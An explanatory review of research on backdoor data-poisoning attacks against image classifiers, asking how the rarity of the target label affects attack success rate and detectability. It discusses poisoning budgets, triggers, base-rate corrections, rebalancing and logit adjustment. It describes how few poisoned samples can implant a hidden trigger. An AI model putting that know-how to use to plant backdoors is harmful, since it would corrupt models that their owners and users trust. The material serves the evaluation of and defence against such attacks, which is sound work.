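# How the rarity of the target label affects the strength and detectability of a backdoor

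## What is a backdoor's target label, and when is it rare?

A backdoor is a behaviour that a machine-learning model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On ordinary inputs, the model works as its owner expects. When the trigger is present, the model gives one output that an attacker chose in advance, called the target label. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means adding a small number of doctored examples to the training set. The model then learns the backdoor through normal training.

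*Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) points out that most backdoor research uses datasets in which every class has the same number of examples. Real datasets are seldom so balanced, so an attacker may be able to choose a target label with thousands of examples or one with a few dozen. That choice might change how well the backdoor works and how easy it is to detect, but few experiments vary it on purpose.

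### One backdoor from start to finish

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs, 5,000 in each of ten classes. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) reproduced a well-known attack on it. The trigger is a black-and-white pattern, three pixels by three, in the corner of the image. Suppose the target label is "bird". The attacker stamps the pattern on some randomly chosen training images, most of which show trucks, frogs and other non-birds, and changes their labels to "bird".

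The dataset's owner then trains a model on it as usual, adjusting the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels. The animal's shape doesn't help the model label a frog "bird". The corner pattern is the only feature that all the doctored images share, so the model learns to associate it with "bird". After training, the model labels a new photograph of a truck "truck", but if the pattern is added to the corner, it labels the photograph "bird". Tsipras and colleagues tried different target labels and found the attack very effective with only about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set.

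The trigger can also be a physical object. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a traffic-sign detector that misclassified stop signs as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time when a yellow square was on the sign. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor, so an owner who tested only on clean images would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor.

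The attackers in these two cases have different powers. In the CIFAR-10 case, the attacker supplies data and somebody else trains the model. Gu and colleagues assume a dishonest contractor who runs the whole training process and may change its settings or even set the model's parameters by hand. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. Around 50 poisoned samples in a face-recognition set of about 600,000 still gave a success rate above 90%. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of attacks and defences, also sorts attacks by whether the attacker supplies data or controls training. *SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate defences, adds malicious training code and direct changes to the weights as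 ways to insert a backdoor.

When the target label is rare, an attacker who controls training can adjust it to make up for the shortage of examples, but one who only supplies data cannot change the victim's training procedure. Pang and colleagues, who experimented on image sets with rare classes, assume the attacker has full control of training.

Attacks also differ in whether the attacker changes the labels. The CIFAR-10 attack above is a dirty-label attack, since the attacker relabels the triggered images with the target label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. (*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) uses both terms this way; older papers also use "poison-label" and "label-consistent".) *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) gives two reasons why researchers turned to clean-label attacks: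 a dirty-label attacker needs access to the labelling process, and a person who looks through the data is likely to notice a frog labelled "bird". However, the model learns a weaker association between the trigger and the target label in a clean-label attack, because it can recognise a real bird without using the trigger in the corner of the picture.

### What researchers count

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs, from outside the target class, that receive the target label. The definition in Tsipras and colleagues excludes the target class. This matters because, if the target label is "bird", a triggered image of a bird that the model labels "bird" is no evidence of a backdoor. *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack* (Peng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) instead averages over all triggered test inputs. This can inflate the ASR by up to ten percentage points on a balanced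 ten-class test set, and by up to 40 points if the target class makes up 40% of the test set. The looser formula can therefore inflate the ASR more when the target label is common. Clean accuracy, the companion measure, is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

Two further measures describe how much poison there is. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned samples as a share of all training data, as *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) defines it. Wu and colleagues tested rates from 0.1% to 10%. The poison share of the target class is narrower: of all the training samples that carry the target label, how many are poisoned? With r poisoned samples and n clean ones, it is

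s = r / (n + r).

Papers sometimes report the poisoned share of a single class and sometimes the poisoned share of the whole dataset, and the two can differ greatly. Tsipras and colleagues warn that poisoning 6% of one CIFAR-10 class means poisoning only 0.6% of the dataset.

The imbalance ratio (IR) measures how uneven a dataset is by dividing the size of the largest class by the size of the smallest. Large classes are called head classes and small ones tail classes. In an example from Pang and colleagues, a driving dataset has thousands of samples each for pedestrians and vehicles, but only tens for strollers and animals. An IR of 1 means that all classes are the same size, but they can still be small. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have an IR of 1 and the same number of training images, but CIFAR-100 spreads them over 100 classes, which leaves 500 for each. As a result, 75 dirty-label images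 would make up about 13% of a target class in CIFAR-100, compared with 1.5% in CIFAR-10.

A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then ran it over a training set with 100 poisoned images among 50,000 and ranked the images by how poorly their labels matched the classifier's predictions. The 300 worst matches included about 20 of the poisoned images. If we count those 300 as flagged, the true positive rate is about 20% and the false positive rate about 0.6%. Even at that low false positive rate, about 280 of the 300 flagged images are clean, because the training set has far more clean images than poisoned ones.

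### Three things that go by the name "rare"

In classification, a rare target label is a class with few training samples, even if the objects in that class are common in the world. Strollers, for example, are scarce in driving data but common on pavements.

Regression models output a number instead of a class, so a target value is rare when few training examples have labels near it, such as an age of 97 in a set of portraits of mostly young adults. Rarity here is a matter of degree, and examples labeled 95 or 96 still teach the model something about 97.

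An unusual input is different from a rare target label. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) studied backdoors in federated learning, where many users train copies of a model on their own private data and a central server averages the copies. Some of the users are attackers, and their backdoor works on what Wang and colleagues call edge-case examples. A set of labelled examples (x, y) qualifies if every input x in it has probability at most p under the distribution of inputs, for some small p above zero. The definition puts no conditions on the labels, so the "tails" in the title are unlikely inputs, not tail classes.

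In the paper's main image example, the attackers collect photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not occur in CIFAR-10, and label them "truck". The unusual plane is itself the trigger, so the attackers don't need to add a pattern to the images. The target label is as common as any other, because "truck" is one of ten classes of equal size. In another example, the attackers take handwritten sevens from old Swedish church records and label them "1".

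Wang and colleagues also made the inputs less rare by giving some of the edge-case examples, correctly labelled, to honest users. The attack weakened as the honest users' share grew, though it was still fairly strong when they held half of the examples. Their explanation is that honest training on the same kind of input erases the backdoor. This is decent evidence that a backdoor lasts better where clean data is scarce. However, the experiment varied the supply of correctly labelled planes, not the number of trucks, so it isn't evidence for or against an effect of rare target labels.

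### The base-rate problem

A model with no backdoor still makes mistakes, and when its training data is uneven, its wrong predictions tend to be common labels. A trigger can cause more mistakes by covering part of the image. When Gu and colleagues put a yellow square on traffic signs, the average accuracy of their network without a backdoor fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. If the attacker's target label is common, some of these mistakes will be counted as successful attacks even though no backdoor caused them.

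The remedy is to run a clean model on the same triggered inputs and measure how often it gives the target label. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, proposed subtracting this base rate from the poisoned model's ASR and showed that it can be large for text classifiers. In one test on film-review sentences, with sentence structure as the trigger, one type of network gave the target label to 93.08% of triggered sentences after poisoning, but a clean copy gave it to 47.59%. For an attack that rewrites hateful or harmless posts in the style of poetry, the figures were 90.04% and 88.55%, so the backdoor added only about 1.5 percentage points. Some of the rewriting had changed what the sentences meant, so the target label was sometimes correct. Crude inserted-word triggers did much better by this measure, with 100% after poisoning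 against a base rate of 8.92%.

Small image patches probably have lower base rates than rewritten sentences, but image triggers can also have high base rates. In *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022), specially optimised triggers reached an ASR of up to 45.65% on a model with no backdoor.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a comparison between common and rare targets. A driving dataset has 10,000 images. The largest class, "car", has 4,000 and the smallest, "stroller", has 40, so the IR is 100. An attacker adds 60 dirty-label images targeting one of these two classes, a poisoning rate of about 0.6% in either case. The tester then puts the trigger on images outside the target class and runs both a backdoored and a clean model on them.

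| Invented example | Target "car" | Target "stroller" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training images in the target class | 4,000 | 40 |
| Poison share of the target class | 1.5% | 60% |
| ASR of the backdoored model | 80% | 70% |
| Base rate: clean model, same triggered images | 20% | 1% |
| ASR minus base rate | 60 points | 69 points |
| Gain as a share of the room left above the base rate | 75% | 70% |

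The common target scores higher on raw ASR, but the rare target scores higher once the base rate is subtracted. The last row divides this gain by the largest gain possible, which puts the common target ahead again. The division corrects a bias in subtraction, which limits any attack on "car" to a gain of 80 points because the base rate is 20%.

A formula in Peng and colleagues has the same form. If an input already has probability α of belonging to the target class, and the attacker relabels triggered examples with probability p, the expected probability of the target label on the triggered input is α + (1 − α)p. Solving for p gives the calculation in the last row. This calculation assumes that the trigger never pushes an input away from the target label, which seems reasonable for most backdoors. When the two corrections disagree, as they do here, it is better to report both underlying rates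 than to say which backdoor is stronger.

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) instead measures ASR only on inputs that the backdoored model classified correctly before the trigger was added. This excludes inputs that the model would have misclassified anyway, but not errors that the trigger causes merely by interfering with the input. Accounting for those errors still requires the clean model.

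### Strength and detectability

The first question about a rare target label is whether it makes the backdoor stronger or weaker, meaning a higher or lower corrected ASR for the same number of poisoned samples. The second is whether it makes the backdoor easier or harder to detect. A defender can detect a backdoor by searching the training data for poisoned samples or by examining the finished model, and Wu and colleagues treat these methods separately.

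A backdoor's strength and detectability can change independently. Peng and colleagues note that dirty-label attacks often need to poison only about 1% of the training set to reach nearly 100% ASR. They add that the very tight link between trigger and target label also makes many of these attacks detectable, because some internal activations become abnormally large and the model's predictions on triggered inputs hardly change when a defender adds noise. Their variant, which relabels only some of the triggered images, matched or beat the ASR of the standard attacks and was harder to detect with the two defences they tried.

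The amount of poison also has mixed effects. In tests by Wu and colleagues, more poison generally raised the ASR when there was no defence. It also did so under most defences that try to filter out poisoned samples, probably because more of those samples get past the filter. Against defences that briefly retrain the model on clean data, the ASR first rose with the poisoning rate and then dropped sharply. Wu and colleagues suggest an explanation based on one attack they examined closely. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoored model still fitted the clean data almost perfectly, with 99% accuracy, so retraining changed little. At 10%, its accuracy on that data fell to 92%, and retraining changed the weights enough to damage the backdoor.

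## Why would the frequency of the target label matter?

When the target label is rare, a given number of poisoned images makes up a larger share of the images with that label, which should help the model associate the trigger with it. But the label is still less common than others, and models trained on imbalanced data tend to avoid predicting rare labels, which should weaken the backdoor. These effects cancel exactly for an ideal learner, but real training falls short of that ideal, so either effect can be stronger.

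### How much of the target class is poison

In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned share of the target label's images is s = r / (n + r), where r is the number of poisoned images and n is the number of clean ones. This share reaches one half when r = n, which takes 100 poisoned images if the label has 100 clean ones and 5,000 if it has 5,000.

Researchers often make an uneven, or "long-tailed", version of CIFAR-10 by deleting images so that each class is smaller than the last by a constant factor. At an IR of 50, which Pang and colleagues used, the class sizes fall from 5,000 to 100 and the whole set has about 14,000 images. Suppose an attacker picks 10% of them at random, about 1,400, adds the trigger and gives them all the target label. The random pick includes a tenth of the target class itself, which leaves 4,500 clean images if the target is the largest class and 90 if it is the smallest.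 The poison share is then

1,400 / (4,500 + 1,400) ≈ 24% for the largest class, and

1,400 / (90 + 1,400) ≈ 94% for the smallest.

The attack also raises the smallest class's label from 0.7% of the dataset to about 11%, making it the fourth most common of the ten labels. At this budget, a "rare" target is no longer rare in the training data. Smaller budgets change the label's frequency much less, as the table shows. All of these figures are calculated from the class sizes, not measured in experiments.

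| Poisoned images | Poison share, largest class | Poison share, smallest class | Label's share of dataset, largest class | Label's share of dataset, smallest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (0.1%) | 0.3% | 12% | 36% | 0.8% |
| 140 (1%) | 2.8% | 59% | 36% | 1.7% |
| 1,400 (10%) | 24% | 94% | 42% | 11% |

Pang and colleagues suggest that the link between trigger and label is easier to learn when the target is a tail class, because poisoned images make up most of that class. When the target is a head or medium-sized class, they argue, the model must assign one label to two quite different kinds of image in comparable numbers.

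Random selection also puts a common target at a slight disadvantage. If the target is the largest class, 500 of the 1,400 triggered images already belonged to it, so only 900 train the model to follow the trigger over the rest of the picture, compared with 1,390 if the target is the smallest class. An attacker could avoid this by poisoning only images from other classes. The share of target-labeled images that are poisoned would barely change, to 22% for the largest class and 93% for the smallest.

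The calculation is different for clean-label attacks because the attacker can't add images to the target class. The label's count stays the same, and a class of 100 images can contain at most 100 poisoned ones.

### The pull towards common labels

Bayes' rule shows how a label's frequency enters a prediction. As *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) sets out, the probability of label y for an image x in the training data is proportional to P(x | y) × P(y): how typical the image is of the label, times how common the label is. Comparing the target label t with the image's true label c and taking logarithms gives

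log [P(t | x) / P(c | x)] = log [P(t) / P(c)] + log [P(x | t) / P(x | c)].

The first term on the right is the prior, which depends only on how common the two labels are. The second is the evidence, which depends on the image. On a triggered image, the trigger is evidence for t and the rest of the image is evidence for c.

Suppose the attacker has poisoned only 14 images and the model has partly learned the trigger, so that on a particular image the trigger exactly offsets the rest of the picture. The evidence term is then zero, and the odds depend only on the prior. If the true class is the fifth largest, with about 880 images, the odds in favour of the target are 5.7 to 1 (85%) when the target is the largest class and 0.13 to 1 (11%) when it is the smallest. The same partly learned trigger therefore succeeds only if the target is common.

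Now suppose the model has learned the trigger well, and the evidence favours the target by a factor of 1,000. The odds become about 5,700 to 1 for the common label and 130 to 1 for the rare one. The prior still changes the odds by the same factor, but the trigger works in both cases.

In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that uneven datasets are more vulnerable to backdoors mainly because of this kind of majority bias. In their main experiments, the attacker relabelled images from small classes as the largest class, and the attack success rate rose with the IR. That fits the log-odds account, but the target stayed common throughout, so the experiments don't compare a common target with a rare one. Regression models have a different bias, towards the average value.

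Ordinary training can add to the bias. A neural network's final layer computes a score for each label, called a logit, by multiplying the image's features by that label's weights. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues note in slides for *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment* (2020) that these weights may be smaller for rare labels, so the same features produce a lower score.

During training, each image raises the score of its own label and lowers the scores of the others. In the clean long-tailed set, 100 images push the smallest class's score up and 13,900 push it down. *Adaptive Logit Adjustment Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) describes earlier work in object detection that tried to reduce these "discouraging gradients" from head classes to tail classes. A backdoor is partly protected from them because none of the 13,900 images contains the trigger. These images lower the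 target's score in general, but they don't directly weaken the link between trigger and target.

### Why frequency cancels out in the ideal case

The half-learned trigger above supplied the same evidence whether the target was common or rare. In the training data, it doesn't. If the trigger appears only in poisoned images, the probability of finding it among images with the target label is s, which is much higher for a rare target. With N images in the whole set, Bayes' rule multiplies this by the label's frequency:

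P(trigger | t) × P(t) = r / (n + r) × (n + r) / N = r / N.

The number of clean images, n, cancels out. In the 10% example, multiplying poison share by label frequency gives 24% × 42% for the largest class and 94% × 11% for the smallest. Both come to 10%, the poisoning rate, because the rare target's higher poison share exactly offsets its lower frequency.

For every other label the product is zero, because no image with another label contains the trigger. The ideal probability of the target given the trigger is therefore

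P(t | trigger) = (r / N) / (r / N + 0) = 1,

however common the target is. The rest of the picture doesn't change this either, since every triggered truck in the training set carries the target label too.

The argument assumes that the trigger is absent from clean data. Suppose the attacker poisons 14 images, but 14 clean images also contain the pattern, spread over the classes in proportion to their size. If the target is the largest class, about five of those clean images have the target label, so 19 of the 28 images with the pattern (68%) have that label. If the target is the smallest class, about 50% do. A common target should therefore have an advantage when the trigger resembles something that occurs naturally.

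Manoj and Blum (2021) proved a related result for models that choose between two labels in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. The model combines features of the input, some of which are always zero in clean data, and the trigger makes one of them nonzero without changing any other feature. The result assumes that the learner picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training set, and that some rule makes no mistakes on clean or poisoned examples. With enough poisoned examples, the backdoor will then, with high probability, reach any success rate below 100% that the attacker chooses, for either target label.

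The number of poisoned examples sufficient to implant a backdoor grows with the complexity of the model and the success rate the attacker wants. It doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, so the poison can be a vanishingly small fraction of the training set. The bound also has no term for the target label's frequency, even though the theorem allows one class to make up as little as 2% of the data. But the theorem only gives a sufficient number of poisoned examples, so the target's frequency could still matter when there are fewer.

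Restricting the learner can change the result. In another theorem, Manoj and Blum limit the size of the model's weights, a form of regularisation, and consider triggers that are small compared with the gap between the two classes. Once the training set contains enough poison, the restricted model has to get some examples wrong, and which ones may depend on how many there are of each kind. Manoj and Blum don't work out what this means for rare labels, but it is one way class sizes could matter again.

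### Where real training differs

If label frequency has no effect in the ideal case, it can matter only because real training has too little data, limits on the model's weights, and an optimiser that learns some patterns sooner than others. For instance, 14 poisoned images are too few to establish whether the corner pattern or some chance feature of those images explains the label. The model may therefore learn a rule that responds weakly to the trigger on a new image, and its prediction then depends more on the prior, which favours a common target.

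A trigger competes better with other features when the target label is rare. In the 10% example, a model that used the trigger as its only sign of the target label would miss just 90 clean images, or 0.6% of the training set, if the target were the smallest class. If the target were the largest class, it would miss 4,500 images, or 32%. The trigger is the best single predictor of the rare label, so a model that learns the most useful features first should pick it up early. For the common label, the natural appearance of the class is more useful.

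This account also suggests that the trigger might crowd out the natural features of a tail class and lower its clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues found little sign of that. They tested an "input-aware" attack, which generates a different trigger for each image, on the long-tailed CIFAR-10 set. Clean accuracy on the smallest classes was 64.9% when the target was one of them and 65.3% when it was one of the largest. For WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, this accuracy was higher with a rare target (65.4%) than with a common one (63.0%). These figures are averages over four classes, so they could hide a moderate loss in the target class, but a large one should have been visible.

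Both the poison share and the prior should matter most when the attacker has few poisoned images. In the table, the poison share favours the smallest class over the largest by a factor of 44 with 14 poisoned images, 21 with 140 and only 4 with 1,400. The prior favours the largest class by the same factors, because each factor is the ratio of the two classes' total images, including the poisoned ones. Adding the same number of poisoned images to either class brings that ratio closer to 1.

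A larger budget also lets the model learn the trigger properly, and once an attack succeeds almost every time, the frequency of the target can have little effect on its success rate. Lin and colleagues found that the IR made almost no difference to a trigger that already worked nearly every time, but it did once they blurred the triggered images with random noise. Some of that difference may come from the base rate, since noise probably makes even a clean model guess the largest class more often. If the budget is too small to teach the model anything about the trigger, only the base rate remains. The best budgets for finding an effect are therefore those in between, where attacks succeed some of the time.

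### What rebalancing changes

When some labels are much rarer than others, people often correct for the imbalance during training. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) describes a dataset with 6,472 images of its most common snake species and five of its rarest. Without a correction, a model trained on it would seldom recognise the rare species.

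Reweighting scales each image's contribution to the training loss in inverse proportion to how common its label is. Resampling draws images from rare classes more often. In their full form, both give every label the same total weight, a tenth each in a ten-class dataset. That removes the advantage of a common label but leaves the poison share, s, unchanged, so the two effects no longer cancel. In ordinary training, 1,400 poisoned images have 10% of the total weight whatever the target is. After rebalancing, they have s / 10, which is 2.4% if the target is the largest class and 9.4% if it is the smallest. With 140 poisoned images, the figures are 0.3% and 5.9%. Rebalancing should therefore weaken backdoors with common targets and make those with rare targets stronger by comparison. When there are few poisoned images, backdoors with rare targets should also be stronger than in ordinary training.

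An owner who doesn't know about the poisoned images will count them when reweighting the classes. Before the attack, reweighting would give each image in the smallest class 14 times the average weight. After the attack, that class has 1,490 images, and each gets about 0.94 times the average. The 90 genuine images lose the extra weight that was supposed to help the model recognise them.

Logit adjustment, which Menon and colleagues introduced, works on the model's scores instead. In its simplest form, the model trains normally and then chooses the label with the highest value of

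f_y(x) − τ log π_y,

where f_y(x) is the score for label y, π_y is the label's frequency in the training set, and τ sets the strength of the correction. At τ = 1, this subtracts the whole prior term from the log-odds. Another version adds τ log π_y to the scores during training, so that the model learns to make up for it. In both versions, a rare target gains most on images from large classes, and a common target loses most on images from small ones.

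Pang and colleagues' results for the input-aware attack follow this pattern closely. They divided the classes of the long-tailed CIFAR-10 set into large, medium and small, and reported the ASR for each combination of target and source (the class that the triggered image really belongs to):

| Target | Source | ASR without logit adjustment | ASR with logit adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large class | Large classes | 94.4% | 89.2% |
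| Large class | Medium classes | 94.5% | 79.6% |
| Large class | Small classes | 92.3% | 64.1% |
| Small class | Large classes | 94.3% | 99.6% |
| Small class | Medium classes | 94.1% | 98.4% |
| Small class | Small classes | 93.4% | 94.5% |

Before the adjustment, the target label's frequency made hardly any difference to the attack success rate (ASR). Afterwards, the average ASR was 74.8% for common target labels and 97.5% for rare ones. Pang and colleagues say only that the adjustment may move the boundary between clean and backdoored images, but the log-odds account also predicts which source classes change most.

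The other dirty-label attacks changed less. WaNet fell from 95.1% to 92.2% with a large target and rose from 96.6% to 98.1% with a small one. Pang and colleagues' own attack fell by about half a point in both cases. On a long-tailed CIFAR-100 set with an IR of 10, all three attacks moved in the predicted direction, but by two points or less. The paper doesn't report the spread between runs, so differences this small could be noise.

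Lin and colleagues also tried logit adjustment on a simple patch trigger. The ASR fell by 0.1 points at an IR of 2, 0.4 at 10, 2.6 at 100 and 5.4 at 200. If the target was the largest class, as in their main experiments, we would expect these drops from the log-odds account, because the adjustment subtracts more from a common label as the imbalance grows. The attack still worked 94.3% of the time at an IR of 200, so logit adjustment is a weak defence by itself.

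*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that the adjustment assumes P(x | y) is the same in training and in use, meaning that images with a given label look alike in both. Poisoning breaks this assumption, most severely for a rare target. In the 10% example, 94% of the training images labelled with the smallest class contain the trigger, but ordinary images of that class in use do not. The correction for an ordinary image should be based on the 90 clean examples, but an owner who counts labels will use all 1,490. This understates the correction by a factor of 1 / (1 − s), which is about 17 for the smallest class and 1.3 for the largest.

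In Pang and colleagues' tests of the input-aware attack with logit adjustment, however, clean accuracy on the small classes was 82.7% with a small target and 83.5% with a large one, so any such harm was slight. Since their attacker controls training, the adjustment may have used the original class counts, which an owner who receives poisoned data wouldn't have. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that label counts can be a poor guide to a model's prior even in clean data, because a model of limited capacity may not learn the training distribution accurately. It proposes estimating the prior from the model's predictions instead. The paper doesn't test this on poisoned data, where the predictions would have to come from images without the trigger.

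Combining corrections for class imbalance can push a model too far towards rare labels. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested this on a clean, long-tailed version of CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100. Accuracy on the rarest classes was 18.2% with resampling, 26.1% with logit adjustment and 31.4% with both. But using both cut accuracy on the most common classes to 48.7%, from above 62% with either one alone. A model this biased towards rare labels would probably be easier to backdoor with a rare target.

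Some methods for handling uneven data also affect the trigger directly. Pang and colleagues combined existing attacks with a method that distorts training images, for example by cropping or rotating them, and sets the strength of the distortion separately for each class. Strong distortion can damage a trigger enough that the model has trouble learning it. In their setup, a poisoned image gets the distortion chosen for its original class, so the effect depends on both the target class and the classes the attacker takes images from.

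## Are backdoors stronger when mislabelled images point to a rare class?

A dirty-label attack works about equally well whether the target class is large or small, provided there are plenty of poisoned images. The size of the target class may matter much more when there are few poisoned images or the trigger is faint, but no study seems to have tested this properly.

Most of the evidence comes from two papers that appear to disagree. Pang and colleagues moved the target from large classes to small ones and found little change in the attack success rate. Lin and colleagues kept the target on the largest class while shrinking the others, and the success rate rose, by 60 points in one test.

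### Large and small targets with plenty of poison

Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier of modest size, on a long-tailed CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 50 and a long-tailed CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 10. They split the classes into thirds by size and compared target classes from each third. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training images.

They tested three dirty-label attacks: the input-aware attack, WaNet and one of their own, which blends a faint generated pattern into each image. The supplement to Pang and colleagues' 2026 workshop version adds tests with a vision transformer (ViT), a different type of network, and on ImageNet10-LT, a set of ten classes of unequal size from the ImageNet photo collection. It lists the same overall CIFAR-10 averages as the 2024 preprint, so the main results appear unchanged.

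| Dataset and network | Attack | ASR, large target | ASR, medium target | ASR, small target | Small minus large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Input-aware | 93.49% | 92.33% | 93.91% | +0.42 |
| | WaNet | 95.05% | 95.82% | 96.59% | +1.54 |
| | Pang and colleagues' own | 96.70% | 97.49% | 96.88% | +0.18 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Input-aware | 98.09% | 98.20% | 97.66% | −0.43 |
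| | WaNet | 92.55% | 93.33% | 92.71% | +0.16 |
| | Pang and colleagues' own | 98.72% | 98.80% | 98.39% | −0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | Input-aware | 95.46% | 97.25% | 95.68% | +0.22 |
| | WaNet | 94.72% | 95.50% | 96.07% | +1.35 |
| | Pang and colleagues' own | 97.90% | 98.51% | 99.11% | +1.21 |
| ImageNet10-LT | Input-aware | 91.78% | 98.89% | 98.67% | +6.89 |
| | WaNet | 30.44% | 35.22% | 17.78% | −12.66 |
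| | Pang and colleagues' own | 98.22% | 98.44% | 99.11% | +0.89 |

The small target class had a higher attack success rate in nine of the twelve rows, but the difference exceeded 1.6 points in only one. WaNet on CIFAR-10 is the best evidence of a real effect, because with both networks its success rate rises steadily as the target class gets smaller.

Pang and colleagues suggest that the share of the target label's images that are poisoned could explain this climb, but the other two attacks have the same shares and show no such climb on ResNet-18. With 10% poison on CIFAR-10, the share is roughly 24–43% for the three large classes, 53–73% for the medium ones and 81–94% for the small ones.

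This may be because the other two attacks train a trigger generator alongside the classifier. If a target class is hard to reach, the generator can adjust the trigger until it works. WaNet's warp is fixed in advance, so its success may depend more on the target. An attacker who only supplies data can't tune a trigger during the victim's training either, so WaNet may better represent that case.

Differences of one or two points may be due to chance in training, since two runs with different random starts can produce backdoors of different strength. Pang and colleagues don't report repeated runs. The choice of test images adds a smaller error, about 0.2 points, because each CIFAR-10 target has 9,000 triggered test images.

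Their other experiments roughly show how much the ASR can change for unrelated reasons. They varied how strongly their own attack distorts the poisoned images during training, first targeting the largest class and then the fifth largest. At strength 1, the ASR was 3.5 points higher for the largest class (97.0% against 93.5%). At strength 4, it was 4.9 points lower (92.8% against 97.6%). If an unrelated setting can reverse the order of two targets, a gap of 1.5 points is weak evidence.

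ASR can also differ between targets of similar size. One WaNet model, apparently with the largest class as its target, had an ASR of 93.0%. If it is one of the three models behind the large-target average of 95.05%, the other two averaged about 96.1%, close to the figure for small targets. ASR also rose for smaller targets with a ViT, which makes chance a less likely explanation. However, both experiments used the same kinds of object for the large classes and the same kinds for the small ones, so the objects could be responsible rather than class size.

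The supplement to the workshop version also regroups the CIFAR-10 classes, with two large classes, three medium and five small. This would be a useful check, but its table has errors. For the input-aware attack and WaNet, four of the six overall averages are lower than every figure they are supposed to average.

**CIFAR-100 is a weak test of whether rarity matters.** Its largest class has 500 images and its smallest has 50, out of about 19,600 in total. Poisoning 10% of the dataset gives nearly 2,000 triggered images the target label. They make up about 81% of that label's images if the target is the largest class and 98% if it is the smallest. In both cases, the target becomes the most common label, with 10–12% of all images. Since neither the poisoned share nor the model's tendency to predict common labels should differ much between the two targets, we would expect similar results for rare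 and common classes.

**The large gaps on ImageNet10-LT point in opposite directions.** The decimals in the published figures suggest that only one class from each size group was the target, so either gap could come from the classes chosen.

WaNet's gap probably includes a base-rate effect as well. On triggered images from small classes, its ASR was 44.0% with a large target class and 25.3% with a small one. But the model with the large target correctly classified only 36.0% of clean images from small classes, and it probably assigned many of the others to large classes. It correctly classified 86.7% of clean images from large classes, and on triggered images from those classes, ASR was similar for the two targets, at 15.0% with the large one and 12.7% with the small one.

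The figures in the table are not corrected for base rates. Since base rates are usually higher for common labels, subtracting them would probably make backdoors with small target classes look slightly stronger relative to those with large ones. Even so, the CIFAR results suggest that at a 10% budget, the size of the target class changes the ASR by a couple of points at most.

### A common target in increasingly uneven data

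Lin and colleagues studied an attacker who supplies a small amount of data and does not control training. Their main tests of attack strength used MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and a small network with two convolutional layers. The attacker stamped a trigger on images of the digits 1 to 9 and relabelled them "0", which was always the largest class.

The experiments used two kinds of class imbalance. In the long-tailed datasets, class sizes fell gradually, and the attacker poisoned 45 images. In the step datasets, the digit 0 kept all its images, the other nine digits were each cut to the same smaller number, and the attacker poisoned 18 images. The attack success rate rose with the imbalance ratio in both kinds, and it passed 95% in the most uneven step datasets.

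This result is hard to interpret because the number of poisoned images stayed fixed while the dataset shrank as it became more uneven. Eighteen images are 0.03% of the balanced dataset but about 0.29% of the step dataset at an imbalance ratio of 200, which has around 6,300 images. The uneven datasets therefore had a higher poisoning rate as well as a more common target.

Lin and colleagues also compared datasets at a fixed poisoning rate of 0.3%, and those with uneven class sizes were still easier to attack. One set of these tests varied the size of the trigger, measured as the Euclidean norm of the change it makes to the pixel values. The last three rows of the table are calculated from approximate class sizes.

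| Trigger size | IR 1 | IR 2 | IR 10 | IR 100 | IR 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3% | 14.8% | 15.4% | 23.0% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 33.7% | 37.8% | 30.5% | 39.6% | 49.2% |
| 3 | 35.6% | 33.5% | 38.3% | 52.1% | 68.0% |
| 4 | 39.2% | 47.9% | 49.4% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| 6 | 52.3% | 69.6% | 84.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 8 | 90.5% | 90.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| *Poisoned images* | 180 | 99 | 34 | 20 | 19 |
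| *Poison share of the label "0"* | 2.9% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| *Label "0" as a share of the dataset* | 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% | 96% |

In the most uneven dataset, the number of poisoned images and their share of the target class were both about a tenth of what they were in the balanced one. Its attack success rate (ASR) was still higher at every trigger size. The gap was widest for a trigger of size 4, at 60 percentage points, and narrowed to 9.5 points at size 8, where the attack already worked on balanced data.

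The same pattern held for other attacks. With 0.3% of the data poisoned and triggers smaller than 0.8, all nine attacks that Lin and colleagues tried did 6 to 23 percentage points better at an IR of 200 than on balanced data. WaNet, for instance, rose from 35.8% to 55.1%.

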